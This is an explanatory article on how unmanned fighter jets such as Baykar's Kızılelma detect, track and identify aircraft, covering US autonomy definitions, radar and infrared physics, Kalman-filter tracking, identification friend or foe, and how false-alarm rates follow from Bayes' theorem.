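# Autonomous target acquisition in unmanned fighter aircraft

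## What does it mean for an unmanned fighter to acquire a target by itself?

An unmanned fighter is a jet combat aircraft with no pilot on board, designed at least partly to fight other aircraft. Target acquisition means detecting, locating, tracking and identifying another aircraft well enough to guide a missile to it. In a crewed fighter, the pilot and the aircraft's computers share this work. In an unmanned fighter, it falls to onboard software, other aircraft, people at a control station, or some combination of them. A claim that an unmanned fighter acquired a target "by itself" may therefore mean that it did nearly all of this work or only a small part.

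The Turkish manufacturer Baykar announced on 19 November 2026 that its first three Kızılelma jets had joined Türkiye's forces, and called them the world's first operational unmanned fighters, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye’s Kızılelma unmanned fighter jet enters service*.

### The aircraft

Most of the armed drones that became familiar over the past two decades are slow, propeller-driven aircraft for watching and striking targets on the ground. A ground crew flies or closely directs them by radio. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) calls a platform "remotely operated" only if an operator elsewhere actively controls it. Baykar's earlier TB2 and Akıncı drones are of this older type, and the website Military Machine judges that neither can engage enemy aircraft or survive against modern fighters. Air combat requires more speed, sensors that can pick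 out moving aircraft across a wide area, and missiles that can catch a jet. It also leaves a distant crew much less time to steer by video.

Guided missiles also have no pilot, and many find their target in the last seconds of flight with their own sensors. But a missile flies only once, and somebody launches it at a target. An unmanned fighter carries the missiles, and it can search for an hour, follow several aircraft at once, and return without firing. It therefore needs some way to determine when to hold its fire.

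Six aircraft account for most of the public evidence:

- Kızılelma weighs up to 8.5 tonnes at take-off, carries 1.5 tonnes and can stay up for more than three hours, by the figures in Baykar's *KIZILELMA*.
- The MQ-28 Ghost Bat is a jet that Boeing developed in Australia to fly alongside crewed aircraft.
- The YFQ-42A is General Atomics' prototype for the US Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) programme, which is to supply unmanned combat aircraft that work with crewed ones.
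- The YFQ-44A is the defence company Anduril's prototype for the same programme.
- The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that engineers modified so that experimental software can fly it. It carries safety pilots, so it is a test aircraft and not an unmanned fighter.
- The MQ-20 Avenger is an older General Atomics jet drone that now serves as a flying test bed for autonomy software.

### The steps of an engagement

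Fighters with modern missiles are mostly expected to fight beyond visual range, where pilots cannot see each other. Such an engagement has nine steps: search, detect, track, identify, authorise, manoeuvre, launch, guide and assess. The order can vary, and several steps overlap.

During the search, the fighter points its sensors at a volume of sky where a target might be. The main sensor is usually a radar, which sends out radio pulses and picks up their echoes. Some fighters also have an infrared search and track system (IRST), which finds aircraft by their heat and emits nothing. A radar on the ground or on another aircraft may also start the search by sending the target's rough position over a data link (a radio connection that carries tracks, orders and authorisations), so that the fighter has only a small patch of sky to examine.

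The computer registers a detection when a signal stands out clearly enough from the background noise. A single detection gives little more than an object's position at one moment. The computer works out which detections come from the same object and combines them into a track, which is a running estimate of that object's position and velocity. Tracks go out of date quickly, since a jet flying at 250 metres per second covers 2.5 kilometres in ten seconds. An estimate good enough to warn a pilot may therefore be much too imprecise to guide a missile. A firing-quality track is accurate and recent enough to do so, but a sensor that can detect an aircraft cannot always supply one.

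Even an excellent track does not show whose aircraft it is, and a missile will home on a friendly jet as accurately as on a hostile one. Identification is the separate problem of establishing whether the object is an enemy, a friend, a neutral aircraft or an airliner. The evidence may come from radio replies, radar returns, behaviour or other people's reports.

Authorisation is a person's decision to permit the attack. It may cover one named target, or any attack within stated limits. Its timing varies more than that of any other step. A controller can give it a second before launch, or a commander can give it before take-off as rules about where, when and against what the aircraft may shoot. Software can in principle carry out each of the other eight steps. The useful facts about an authorisation are therefore how long before the shot the person gave it and how specific it was.

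The fighter manoeuvres throughout, turning, climbing or accelerating to bring the target within reach of its missiles, preferably while staying out of reach of the target's. It launches a missile once the missile's chance of hitting, calculated from range, speed and angle, is high enough.

The fighter often still has work to do after launch. A long-range radar-guided missile is usually too far from the target at launch to find it with the small radar in its nose. It flies towards a predicted position, takes corrections from the launching fighter or another aircraft on the way, and switches on its own radar near the end. If the track fails before then, the missile may arrive where the target no longer is. In the last step, assessment, the fighter's sensors or its operators establish whether the missile hit and whether a second one is needed.

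### Flight autonomy and mission autonomy

"Autonomy" in these aircraft refers to two kinds of software. Flight autonomy flies the aircraft safely without a pilot's control inputs. It holds speed and height, follows a route, recovers from gusts and lands. Mission autonomy turns a task such as "intercept that aircraft" into manoeuvres, sensor use and proposed shots.

An aircraft can have a great deal of flight autonomy and almost no mission autonomy. A jet might take off, join a patrol and land without anyone touching a control, while a person at a console points the radar, picks the target and decides when to fire. News reports easily blur the two kinds of autonomy. In December 2025, two Kızılelma jets flew in close formation using what Daily Sabah's *Türkiye becomes 1st to add unmanned fighter jet to military inventory* called "smart fleet autonomy". Holding formation at jet speed is a real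 achievement in flight control, but it is not evidence that either aircraft could pick out a hostile jet from among many other aircraft.

Mission autonomy does not necessarily include permission to fire. Two aircraft could run identical code to work out a good shot, but one might have to wait for a person's approval while the other is free to fire.

### Three categories in US policy

Governments have not agreed on what an autonomous weapon is. The US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025, has working definitions in its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that these definitions depend on the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets, and hardly at all on how sophisticated the technology is. They may change soon, because the White House's *National Security Presidential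 Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days. That period ended in early September, but by early December there was no public sign of a new text, so the 2023 definitions are the ones to use.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, is meant to engage only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A "fire and forget" missile qualifies if a pilot has picked its target, and so would much of what an unmanned fighter might do. Suppose the pilot of a crewed fighter selects four enemy jets flying together and assigns them to the unmanned fighter alongside, which then closes in, tracks and ranks the four, times its shots and fires without further human input. This is still semi-autonomous, because the Department of Defense expressly allows such a system to automate acquiring, tracking and identifying potential targets, prioritizing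 the selected ones, timing the shot and homing in, as long as an operator keeps control of the selection. The department gives "a particular flight of enemy aircraft" as an example of a specific target group, but a model of aircraft is too general to count as one.

The boundary of this category is unclear. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a swarm of drones on its way to attack a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive, and the directive is unclear about whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The same thing could happen sooner in the air, since jets scatter faster than tanks. If the four enemy jets split up and a fifth appears, the pilot's selection covers only the original four, and the software has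 to keep track of which ones they are.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". The 2012 version had "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted the removal of "human", but also that the new text defines an operator as a person, so the change means less than it might seem to.

Operator-supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous weapons, although people often describe them as a category between autonomous and human-controlled ones. An unmanned fighter would be operator-supervised if it patrolled a zone, chose a target among the tracks it classed as hostile, announced the shot and fired unless an operator cancelled. The operator could stop the attack, but the fighter would still count as autonomous because it selected the target itself. The operator could cancel the shot only while the data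 link was working.

An unmanned fighter is an autonomous weapon without supervision if it enters a marked block of airspace with its radio off and orders to shoot down any aircraft of a certain type. Even though a commander authorised the engagement and set limits on place and target, the weapon is fully autonomous because no person selected the particular aircraft it attacks. The idea is not new outside air combat. Just Security notes that Israel's Harpy drone, which could find and destroy enemy radar transmitters from the early 1990s, arguably met the definition already.

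The Congressional Research Service also gives the more popular names, which are "human in the loop" for a semi-autonomous weapon, "human on the loop" for a supervised one and "human out of the loop" for a fully autonomous one.

### Four questions for every trial

A manufacturer might write in a press release, "The aircraft carried out an autonomous engagement of an aerial target." That sentence could describe a jet that attacks four aircraft chosen by a pilot, with software flying the intercept and timing the shots. It could also describe a patrol that fires unless somebody objects, or a lone aircraft with its radio off. Engineers commonly call a function autonomous when it runs without control inputs, and in that sense the sentence is accurate in all three cases. Manufacturers also have commercial reasons to keep it vague. Just Security warns that contractors often describe their products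 in whatever terms win contracts, and *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, criticizes "marketing noise" about drones that can supposedly do everything alone.

Knowing an aircraft's capabilities is also not enough to classify it, because its owner can choose to operate a technically autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly complete a whole mission by themselves, but in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, the company's chief executive said an operator makes the final decision on each attack. The directive allows for weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes.

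It is more informative to set the label aside and ask four things about what happened on the day.

1. Who found the target? It may have been the aircraft's own sensor, or a radar elsewhere that passed on the position. Wording matters here. For a missile shot on 29 November 2025, Baykar's *A NEW CHAPTER IN AVIATION HISTORY!* (2025) has the target "marked by" a radar, which could mean several things. Janes, a defence publisher, is more definite: the radar fitted to the Kızılelma detected it.

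2. Who identified it? In a test the organisers normally know beforehand what will be in the sky, and they may have cleared everything else out of it. An aircraft that tracks the only other object on the range has not had to tell an enemy from an airliner.

3. Who authorised the shot? A good answer includes when the person did so and whether the permission named one aircraft or a whole class. It should also give the person's place in the sequence, because an operator who must consent has a different job from one who may object.

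4. Was the target real? It can be a crewed jet, a target drone or a digital target, which is a simulated aircraft that exists only as data. The missile needs the same check. Baykar's *HISTORIC TRIAL FOR BAYRAKTAR KIZILELMA* (2025) announced a "direct hit" on an F-16 of the Turkish Air Force. The F-16 was real and so was the radar lock, but the missile was simulated, and the hit was the result of a calculation.

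## How does the aircraft detect and track another aircraft?

A fighter detects another aircraft by its radar echo or its heat. The physics is the same with or without a pilot, but an unmanned fighter has nobody in the cockpit to dismiss a doubtful blip. The Aviationist (2025) reported that the latest Kızılelma prototype had an AESA radar, the Murad-100A, and an electro-optical tracking sensor, the Toygun, but said it was not known whether the aircraft could detect and engage targets on its own. Open textbooks cover how such sensors work, but mostly not how good the software behind them is, so the numbers below are illustrations and do not describe any particular aircraft.

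### How far a radar can see

A radar measures distance by timing an echo. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, so an echo that returns after 0.4 milliseconds comes from 60 km away. The direction the antenna points gives the target's direction. If the target is approaching or receding, the echo returns at a slightly different frequency, and this Doppler shift gives the target's speed along the line of sight. The shift also lets the radar pick out a low-flying jet against the ground, which returns a much stronger echo but usually with a different shift.

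The main limit on range is that the echo is so weak. The pulse spreads out on its way to the target, so the power falling on each square metre drops with the square of the distance. The echo spreads in the same way on its way back. Received power therefore falls with the fourth power of distance, as the radar equation in the US Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division's *Electronic Warfare and Radar Systems Engineering Handbook* (2012) shows:

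Pᵣ = Pₜ G² λ² σ / ((4π)³ R⁴)

Here Pᵣ is the received power, Pₜ the transmitted power, G the antenna's gain (how strongly it concentrates power in one direction), λ the wavelength and R the distance. Only σ, the radar cross-section, describes the target itself. It measures how much power the target reflects towards the radar, expressed as an area in square metres. It can be far smaller than the aircraft's physical size, and it changes with the angle of view. In one of the handbook's worked examples, a 10-kilowatt radar receives an echo of about 18 trillionths of a watt from an aircraft with a radar cross-section of 9 m² at 31 km.

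If Sₘᵢₙ is the weakest echo that the receiver can reliably pick out, the greatest detection range follows by solving for R:

Rₘₐₓ = [Pₜ G² λ² σ / ((4π)³ Sₘᵢₙ)]^(1/4)

A radar's detection range is proportional to the fourth root of the target's radar cross-section. If a radar detects a 5 m² target at 100 km, it detects a 0.05 m² target at about 31.6 km, because the fourth root of 100 is about 3.16. Reducing the cross-section by 99% therefore reduces the detection range by about 68%. For two jets approaching head-on at 250 metres per second each, this shortens the time between detection and meeting from 200 seconds to about 63.

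Because of the same fourth root, recovering the lost range takes a large increase in transmitted power. Doubling the power increases the range by only 19%, and doubling the range takes sixteen times the power.

### Telling an echo from noise

Every radar receiver produces random electrical noise, and some of it looks like an echo. Radars usually deal with this by setting a threshold, as MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Detection of Targets in Noise and Pulse Compression Techniques* explains. The radar divides the sky into small cells of distance, direction and speed, measures the power in each, and registers a detection wherever the power exceeds the threshold. Noise often exceeds a low threshold and causes false alarms, but raising the threshold to prevent them makes the radar miss faint targets.

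A radar that tests a million cells a second, with a false-alarm probability of one in a million per cell, would produce about one false detection every second. To detect a steady target nine times out of ten at that false-alarm rate, the radar needs an echo roughly 20 times as strong as the noise. It needs a larger margin for a real aircraft, because the echo varies in strength as the aircraft turns and vibrates.

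The radar can detect weaker echoes by adding up the returns from several pulses. The echoes reinforce one another while the noise largely does not, so ten pulses, combined properly, improve the signal-to-noise ratio tenfold and extend the detection range by 78%. However, the beam has to stay on one patch of sky for longer.

A fixed threshold fails when the background changes, as it does over rain or rough ground. Most radars therefore set the threshold for each cell from the average power in the cells around it. This keeps the false-alarm rate roughly constant, but false alarms still increase at sharp boundaries such as the edge of a rain cloud. A second aircraft nearby raises the local average, and with it the threshold, so one jet in a formation can hide another.

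### What an AESA radar adds

Older fighter radars turn a dish to point the beam. An AESA radar has a flat panel of many small modules, each with its own transmitter and receiver. The radar shifts the timing of the waves from one module to the next so that they reinforce one another in a chosen direction. This lets it move the beam almost instantly without moving the panel. According to the Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division, such a radar is more reliable than a conventional air-cooled one and can typically transmit much more average power, but it needs more electricity and usually liquid cooling. On a small unmanned jet, the power and cooling equipment takes up space that could hold fuel or weapons.

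For target acquisition, the main advantage of an active electronically scanned array (AESA) radar is that the computer can choose where to point the beam next. The radar can interrupt its search to check a fast-turning target and resume a few milliseconds later, whereas a mechanically scanned radar returns to a target only when its dish comes round again. An AESA radar can also follow several targets in widely different directions at once.

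Time the radar spends looking in one direction still leaves less for the others. With a beam 3° wide, a search region of 120° by 21° has 280 beam positions. At ten milliseconds each, one complete search takes 2.8 seconds. Looking once a second at each of ten tracked targets takes a tenth of the radar's time, and a faint target might need several looks. In a crewed fighter, the pilot influences how this time is divided by selecting radar modes, but an unmanned fighter's software has to divide it alone. *Multi-Target Radar Search and Track Using Sequence-Capable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used trial and reward to train neural networks to divide a radar's time between searching and tracking. Most of the methods it compared searched about equally well, and the most promising was a network with an attention mechanism, which can process a whole list of tracks together.

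### Why an infrared sensor is silent

A radar pulse can be detected well beyond the range at which its echo is usable, so the target can often detect the radar first. An infrared search and track (IRST) system emits no signal for the target to detect. It is a sensitive heat camera that scans the sky for hot engine exhaust and aircraft skin warmed by friction with the air.

An infrared sensor can measure direction more precisely than a radar. The finest angle a sensor can resolve is roughly its wavelength divided by the width of its opening. For a radar with a 3 cm wavelength and a 60 cm antenna, that is about 3°. For infrared light of 10 micrometres and a 10 cm lens, it is about 0.006°, although real cameras do not always reach this limit. But the atmosphere absorbs infrared, and clouds can block it altogether. The angle from which the sensor views the target also matters more than it does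 for most radars. Published figures for the Eurofighter Typhoon's infrared sensor give a range of 50 km against a subsonic fighter seen from the front and 90 km from behind, where the exhaust is visible.

An infrared search and track (IRST) sensor does not measure distance, which is its bigger drawback for an attack. A radar calculates distance from the time its pulse takes to return, but an IRST only receives light, and a faint source nearby can look just like a bright one far away. Some infrared systems have a laser rangefinder, but a well-equipped target may detect the laser.

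The fighter can work out a target's distance by manoeuvring. Suppose the fighter and a target 40 km away both fly straight. A second target at 80 km, in the same direction and moving twice as fast relative to the fighter, would produce exactly the same sequence of directions until one of the aircraft turned. If the fighter turns and ends up 4 km to one side of where it would have been, the nearer target shifts by 5.7° from its predicted direction and the farther one by 2.9°. The size of the shift gives the distance. At 250 metres per second, moving 4 km sideways takes at least 16 seconds, and the method gives the wrong distance if the target turns in the meantime.

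Two aircraft can locate a target from direction measurements much faster than one can. Each aircraft measures the direction to the target, which lies where the two lines cross. If each direction is accurate to 0.1° and the aircraft fly 20 km apart, they can measure the distance to a target 60 km ahead to within about half a kilometre. If they fly only 2 km apart, the lines are almost parallel and the error grows to more than 4 km. The method also needs a working data link, synchronised clocks, and accurate positions for both aircraft. Two targets are harder to locate because the two lines from each aircraft cross at four points, and only two of those points are targets.

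Infrared sensors supplied the target data in two of the best-known autonomy trials, described in New Atlas' *Autonomous MQ-20 Avenger aces simulated air-to-air kill* and *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*. Neither article explains how the software obtained the distance to the target.

### From detections to a track

Once a radar has detected something, the next goal is often to locate it precisely (Blair, Richards and Long, *Radar Measurements*). The precision depends on the radar's resolution and the strength of the echo. A beam 1° wide is 1,745 metres across at 100 km, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Tracking and Parameter Estimation* (2008). By comparing the echo's strength in slightly different beam directions, the radar can locate the target to about a tenth of the beam's width at typical detection levels, or about 175 metres at that range.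 It can usually measure distance more precisely.

Tracking software improves on single measurements by combining them over time. It repeats four steps:

1. Predict. The software uses each track's last position and velocity to calculate where the target should be now.
2. Compare. It measures how far each new detection lies from each prediction. Detections outside a surrounding region, called the gate, cannot belong to that track.
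3. Assign. It matches the remaining detections to tracks. A detection that fits none may start a new track, but only after several more detections in a plausible sequence.
4. Correct. It moves the estimate from the predicted position towards the detected one.

If no new detection matches a track, the software can "coast" the track on prediction alone, then delete it after several misses. This also removes most false alarms, because noise rarely produces a series of detections that moves like an aircraft.

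The commonest way to predict and correct is the Kalman filter, which carries an estimate of the target's state, x, and a measure of how wrong that estimate may be, P. In the usual notation (the letters have nothing to do with those in the radar equation), the prediction is

x⁻ = F x and P⁻ = F P Fᵀ + Q

F describes how the target moves between measurements, for instance in a straight line at constant speed. Q adds uncertainty for whatever F leaves out, chiefly turns. When a measurement z arrives, the filter calculates the difference between it and the prediction, and how large a difference to expect:

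y = z − H x⁻ and S = H P⁻ Hᵀ + R

H picks out the part of the state that the sensor measures, and R is the measurement's own uncertainty. The correction is then

K = P⁻ Hᵀ S⁻¹, x⁺ = x⁻ + K y and P⁺ = (I − K H) P⁻

The gain, K, sets how much weight the measurement gets. It is close to 1 when the prediction is poor and the sensor is good, so the estimate moves almost all the way to the measurement. With a noisy sensor, K is close to 0.

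For example, the filter might estimate that a target is 60,000 metres away and closing at 500 metres per second, with standard deviations of 80 metres and 30 metres per second. Two seconds later, it predicts a distance of 59,000 metres. The standard deviation of the distance has grown to 100 metres, because two seconds of error in speed adds to the error in distance: 80² + (2 × 30)² = 100². For simplicity, this example sets Q to zero.

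The radar now measures a distance of 59,125 metres, give or take 50. This is 125 metres more than predicted. The gain for distance is 100² / (100² + 50²) = 0.8, so the new estimate is 59,000 + 0.8 × 125 = 59,100 metres. The filter also corrects the speed, even though the radar measured only distance, because a target that is farther away than expected has probably been closing more slowly. The gain for speed is 0.144 per second, so the estimated closing speed falls by 0.144 × 125 = 18 metres per second, to 482. The uncertainties shrink to about 45 metres and 25 metres per second.

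The software uses the same numbers to set the gate. The standard deviation of the difference between detection and prediction is √(100² + 50²), or about 112 metres, so a difference of 125 metres is unremarkable. A detection 500 metres from the prediction would be more than four standard deviations away, and the software would normally assign it to something else.

If Q is too small, the filter becomes overconfident while the target flies straight, then loses it when it suddenly turns. If Q is too large, the track jumps about with every noisy measurement, and the gate is wide enough to admit other aircraft. Many trackers therefore run several motion models at once and give more weight to whichever fits best. They also need modified filters, such as the unscented Kalman filter used by the learned radar scheduler above, because angles and distances can't be converted into positions by simple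 multiplication.

### When targets fly close together

The mathematics of correcting a track with a new measurement is well understood, but deciding which aircraft the measurement belongs to is often harder. Two jets flying 500 metres apart at a distance of 100 km fit inside one 1° radar beam. The radar can still separate them if they are at different distances, since even a modest bandwidth of 1 megahertz distinguishes objects 150 metres apart along the line of sight. If they fly side by side, the radar may register a single target until they get closer to it or move apart.

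A tracker can assign even separate detections to the wrong tracks. For example, it may predict that aircraft A will be at 0 metres along a line and aircraft B at 300, then receive detections at 200 and 450. Matching the closest pair first gives B the detection at 200 and leaves A with the one at 450, which is a poor fit. Minimising the total mismatch works better, and gives A the detection at 200 and B the one at 450. Good trackers do this for all targets together, and some keep several possible assignments until they have enough later detections to choose between them. When two jets cross at close range, the evidence may fit both assignments about equally well, and the tracks can swap.

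A swap matters a great deal if a pilot has authorised an attack on one of the two jets, though it would hardly matter for a general warning that they are ahead. The computer ties the authorisation to a track number, and after a swap that number follows the other aircraft. Whether an unmanned fighter stays semi-autonomous, as US policy defines the term, therefore depends partly on the tracker keeping each number on the right aircraft through a merge, when those aircraft are probably trying to confuse it.

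### Combining several sensors

Radar and infrared sensors make different errors, so combining them greatly improves accuracy. At 60 km, a radar might be accurate to 50 metres in distance but only 300 metres sideways, while an infrared sensor might be accurate to 10 metres sideways but unable to measure distance. Together they locate the target to within 50 metres in distance and 10 metres sideways. The Kalman filter needs little change to combine them, because it processes each measurement in turn, using the H and R for that sensor.

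Recent open research on combining sensors has mostly been on a much smaller scale than air combat. *Fusion of Cellular ISAC and Passive RF Sensing for UAV Detection* (2025) tracked a small drone with a radar and a network of passive radio receivers. The radar followed the drone for nearly the whole flight but became less accurate beyond about 800 metres. The radio receivers worked best where the radar struggled most, and a Kalman filter that combined the two covered the gaps in each. The study first cleaned the radar data by discarding long-range measurements and all but the longest continuous track, and it left real-time fusion to future experiments. A fighter has to fuse its data in flight, before it can know which track will be the longest.

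Fusion can also spread one sensor's error to the combined output. In *Radar-Camera Fused Multi-Object Tracking* (2025), a study of objects on the ground, the camera made up for the radar's missed detections, and the combined tracker kept working on radar alone when the camera failed. But a false radar detection also produced a false person in the combined output, and the radar did noticeably worse when several objects were close together near the sensor. Jets are tracked at much greater distances and speeds, but the failure would be much the same. Software that accepts a detection from any one sensor also accepts every sensor's false alarms, while requiring sensors to agree means missing aircraft that only one of them detects.

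Misalignment between sensors is a less obvious source of error. If the forward directions of the infrared sensor and the radar differ by 0.1°, the positions they give for a target 60 km away differ by about 105 metres. Averaging more measurements does not remove this error, because it is the same every time. The software may even track the target as two aircraft.

### Tracks from elsewhere

An unmanned fighter may receive tracks by data link from a crewed fighter, a radar aircraft or a ground station. This can extend its view far beyond the range of its own sensors and lets it stay silent while another aircraft transmits. But a received track is already out of date when it arrives, so the fighter's computer needs the time of measurement to predict the target's current position. Any error in the sending aircraft's own position and heading also adds to the error in the track.

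The computer then has to determine whether the received track and one of its own describe the same jet. A mistake makes it count one enemy jet as two, or two as one.

Exchanging tracks repeatedly can also make them look more accurate than they are. Suppose aircraft A sends a track to B, which merges it with its own data and sends the result back. If A treats this result as independent evidence, it counts its original measurements twice, and the calculated uncertainty shrinks without any new information. After a few rounds, the track can look accurate enough to fire on when it isn't. Engineers can prevent this by labelling the origin of the data, combining tracks with deliberately cautious formulas, or sending the raw measurements. Sending raw measurements gives the best results but uses the most link capacity, which may be scarce in contested airspace even without jamming.

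### A track good enough to fire on

How good a track must be for firing depends on the missile. For an active radar-guided missile, the track must be good enough to bring the target within view of the seeker, the small radar in the missile's nose.

According to the radar equation, detection range at a given wavelength is proportional to the antenna's width and to the fourth root of the power. If a fighter radar detects a 5 m² target at 100 km, a seeker with an antenna a quarter as wide and a hundredth of the power detects the same target at about 8 km. If the seeker has time to search 10° to either side, it covers about 1.4 km each way at that distance. The track's total error when the seeker switches on, including error from the target's maneuvers since the last update, must be smaller than that.

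A target flying at 250 metres per second that starts a hard 5 g turn is about 100 metres from its predicted straight path after two seconds. After eight seconds it is almost 1.5 km away, outside the area the seeker covers. So a track that was accurate to a few metres eight seconds ago may be useless, while a rougher track updated every second may be good enough.

A stealthy target requires a better track, but the fighter's own radar also detects it less well. Against a radar cross-section of 0.05 m², the same seeker's range drops to 2.5 km and the area it covers shrinks to about 440 metres each way, which the turning target can leave in less than five seconds.

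The system also needs reasonable confidence that the track has followed the same aircraft throughout, and a sound estimate of that aircraft's velocity, because the missile flies to where the target will be. A track that meets all these conditions may still be that of an airliner.

### Guiding the missile after launch

Semi-active radar-guided missiles carry only a receiver. The launching aircraft illuminates the target with its radar, and the missile homes on the reflection. The Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division calls these missiles the most common case of a radar whose transmitter and receiver are in different places. The aircraft has to keep its radar pointed at the target until impact, which restricts its movements and reveals its position.

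An active missile needs help from the launching aircraft for only part of its flight. The Turkish Gökdoğan, which the Kızılelma carries, is one such missile. According to The Aviationist, it has a range of more than 65 km and an active radar seeker, and it can lock on after launch, with target updates sent by data link from the launching aircraft.

Before launch, the fighter loads the target's position and velocity into the missile. The missile calculates a meeting point and tracks its own movement with accelerometers and gyroscopes. Each correction from the fighter moves the meeting point. If the corrections stop, the missile continues toward the last predicted meeting point.

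Once the seeker has locked on to an echo, the missile can finish the attack without the fighter, which may turn away. Most missiles steer by a rule called proportional navigation. If the direction to the target stays constant while the distance shrinks, the two are on a collision course. The missile therefore measures how fast that direction is rotating and turns to stop the rotation:

a = N V ω

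The missile's sideways acceleration is a = NVω, where V is the closing speed, ω is the rate at which the line of sight to the target rotates, and N is a constant, usually between 3 and 5. If N is 4, the closing speed is 1,000 metres per second and the line of sight rotates at half a degree per second, the missile has to accelerate sideways at about 35 metres per second squared, or 3.6 g.

The seeker receives only a predicted position and speed to search around, not the pilot's reasons for choosing the target. If two aircraft are in the search area when the seeker switches on, it may lock on to the wrong one. Accurate updates from the fighter shortly before then reduce this risk by shrinking the search area.

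## How can it tell an enemy from a friend or an airliner?

An airliner and a bomber at the same height and speed produce nearly the same track, and measuring their positions more precisely does not help to tell them apart. The fighter needs other evidence, most of which shows the type of aircraft but not its owner. Russia and Ukraine both fly the MiG-29, for example, and Iran bought F-14s from the United States in the 1970s. Even the type and owner together do not show what the crew intends to do.

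### Coded replies

In identification friend or foe (IFF), a ship or fighter sends a coded radio signal, and a transponder on the other aircraft replies automatically. US forces sort the replies into modes. Modes 1 and 2 are military codes. Mode 3 is a four-digit code that air traffic controllers assign to both civil and military aircraft, and Mode C reports altitude. Modes 4 and 5 are encrypted, so only an aircraft with the right key can reply.

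A valid encrypted reply is very good evidence that an aircraft is friendly. An aircraft that doesn't reply may be hostile, but it may also be an airliner, which has no military keys, or a friendly jet with a broken transponder, an expired key or an antenna blocked by the fuselage. The equipment that sends the query can also fail.

Civil codes are much weaker evidence because any aircraft can transmit one. Before an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988, US crews in the Persian Gulf had seen Iranian military aircraft reply in civil and military modes and sometimes follow airline routes. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reported this and concluded that only the encrypted Mode 4 code could settle whether to attack.

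### Radar signatures

The spinning blades of a jet engine modulate the radar signal they reflect, adding frequencies on either side of the aircraft's main Doppler shift. The spacing between these frequencies is the number of blades multiplied by the rotation rate, so 30 blades turning 150 times a second put them 4,500 hertz apart. Software compares the pattern with a library of known engines. Since the rotation rate changes with the throttle, the software usually needs the frequencies from more than one set of blades to identify the engine.

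This method, called jet engine modulation, works only while the radar has a view into the intake or exhaust, and many stealthy aircraft hide their engine blades behind a curved duct. It also identifies only the engine, and different aircraft, such as the F-15 and the F-16, can have the same one.

A radar can also measure an aircraft's length. The radar's resolution along the line of sight is the speed of light divided by twice its bandwidth, so a radar with a bandwidth of 150 megahertz can separate points one metre apart. At that resolution, an F-14 seen nose-on produces a row of echoes up to 19 one-metre cells long, and an Airbus A300 produces a row up to 54 cells long.

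Inverse synthetic aperture radar forms a two-dimensional image of a target from the slightly different Doppler shifts of its nose, wings and tail as it turns. At a wavelength of 3 cm, a turn of 0.86° is enough to separate points one metre apart across the line of sight. The image is poor when an aircraft flies straight at the radar, because the angle of view hardly changes, and a sudden manoeuvre blurs it. The radar also has to stay on the target longer than it does to update a track.

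### Cameras and radio emissions

A camera gives the most direct evidence of an aircraft's type, but only at fairly short range. An infrared camera that resolves 0.006° can separate points about 5 metres apart at 50 km, so a fighter with a 10-metre wingspan appears about two spots wide. At 10 km it appears about ten spots wide, which is probably enough to tell it from an airliner but not from another fighter. A visible-light camera can resolve much finer detail in clear air, but it is of little use at night, and cloud blocks both types. Image-recognition software may also fail on angles, lighting or paint schemes that were missing from its training images.

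If the other aircraft has its radar on, a passive receiver can often identify the radar. Each model has characteristic frequencies, pulse lengths and intervals between pulses, which software can look up. But several types of aircraft may carry the same radar, an enemy may imitate another radar's signals, and a crew that wants to stay hidden will leave the radar off.

### Behaviour, origin and reports from others

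Airliners mostly keep to airways and timetables, so an aircraft that follows neither attracts suspicion, as does one that takes off from a military airfield. This evidence is weak because airliners run late, some airfields serve both civil and military aircraft, and an attacker may deliberately fly like an airliner.

Friendly aircraft can also report their identity and position over a data link such as Link 16, which US and allied forces use. A report can identify an aircraft immediately if it arrives in time and the receiving computer matches it to the right track. When a friendly jet drops off the network, the computer has only the track of an unknown aircraft at that position.

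### Why half the alarms can be false

Suppose a fighter's software weighs all this evidence and labels each track hostile or not. It flags 99% of hostile aircraft and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Suppose also that 10 of 1,000 tracks in a busy region are hostile. On average, the software flags 9.9 of those 10 and 9.9 of the other 990. Half of its alarms are false, so a fighter that fired at every one would attack as many friends and airliners as enemies.

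The general rule is Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to use with odds:

odds after an alarm = odds before × (chance of an alarm if hostile ÷ chance of an alarm if not)

Before an alarm, the odds that a track is hostile are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. An alarm multiplies those odds by 0.99 / 0.01 = 99, which makes them 1 to 1. The software's accuracy determines only the multiplier. If 500 of the 1,000 tracks were hostile, the same software would raise 495 true alarms and 5 false ones, so 99% of its alarms would be correct. A classifier tested with many enemies and few bystanders can therefore look far more trustworthy than it would be near a busy air route.

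A second, equally good source whose errors are independent of the first's multiplies the odds by 99 again. About 9.8 hostile aircraft and 0.1 others would trigger both, so 99% of the double alarms would be correct. Requiring both alarms would also make the fighter miss about 2% of enemies instead of 1%. Even a second source that catches only 90% of hostile aircraft and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would raise the share of correct alarms from 50% to 90%.

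But the errors are often related. Two classifiers may have been trained on the same images, or a radar and a camera may both examine the wrong aircraft because the tracker has swapped two tracks. If half of the first source's false alarms have a cause that also misleads the second, about five false alarms remain alongside the 9.8 true ones, so only about two-thirds of the alarms raised by both sources are correct.

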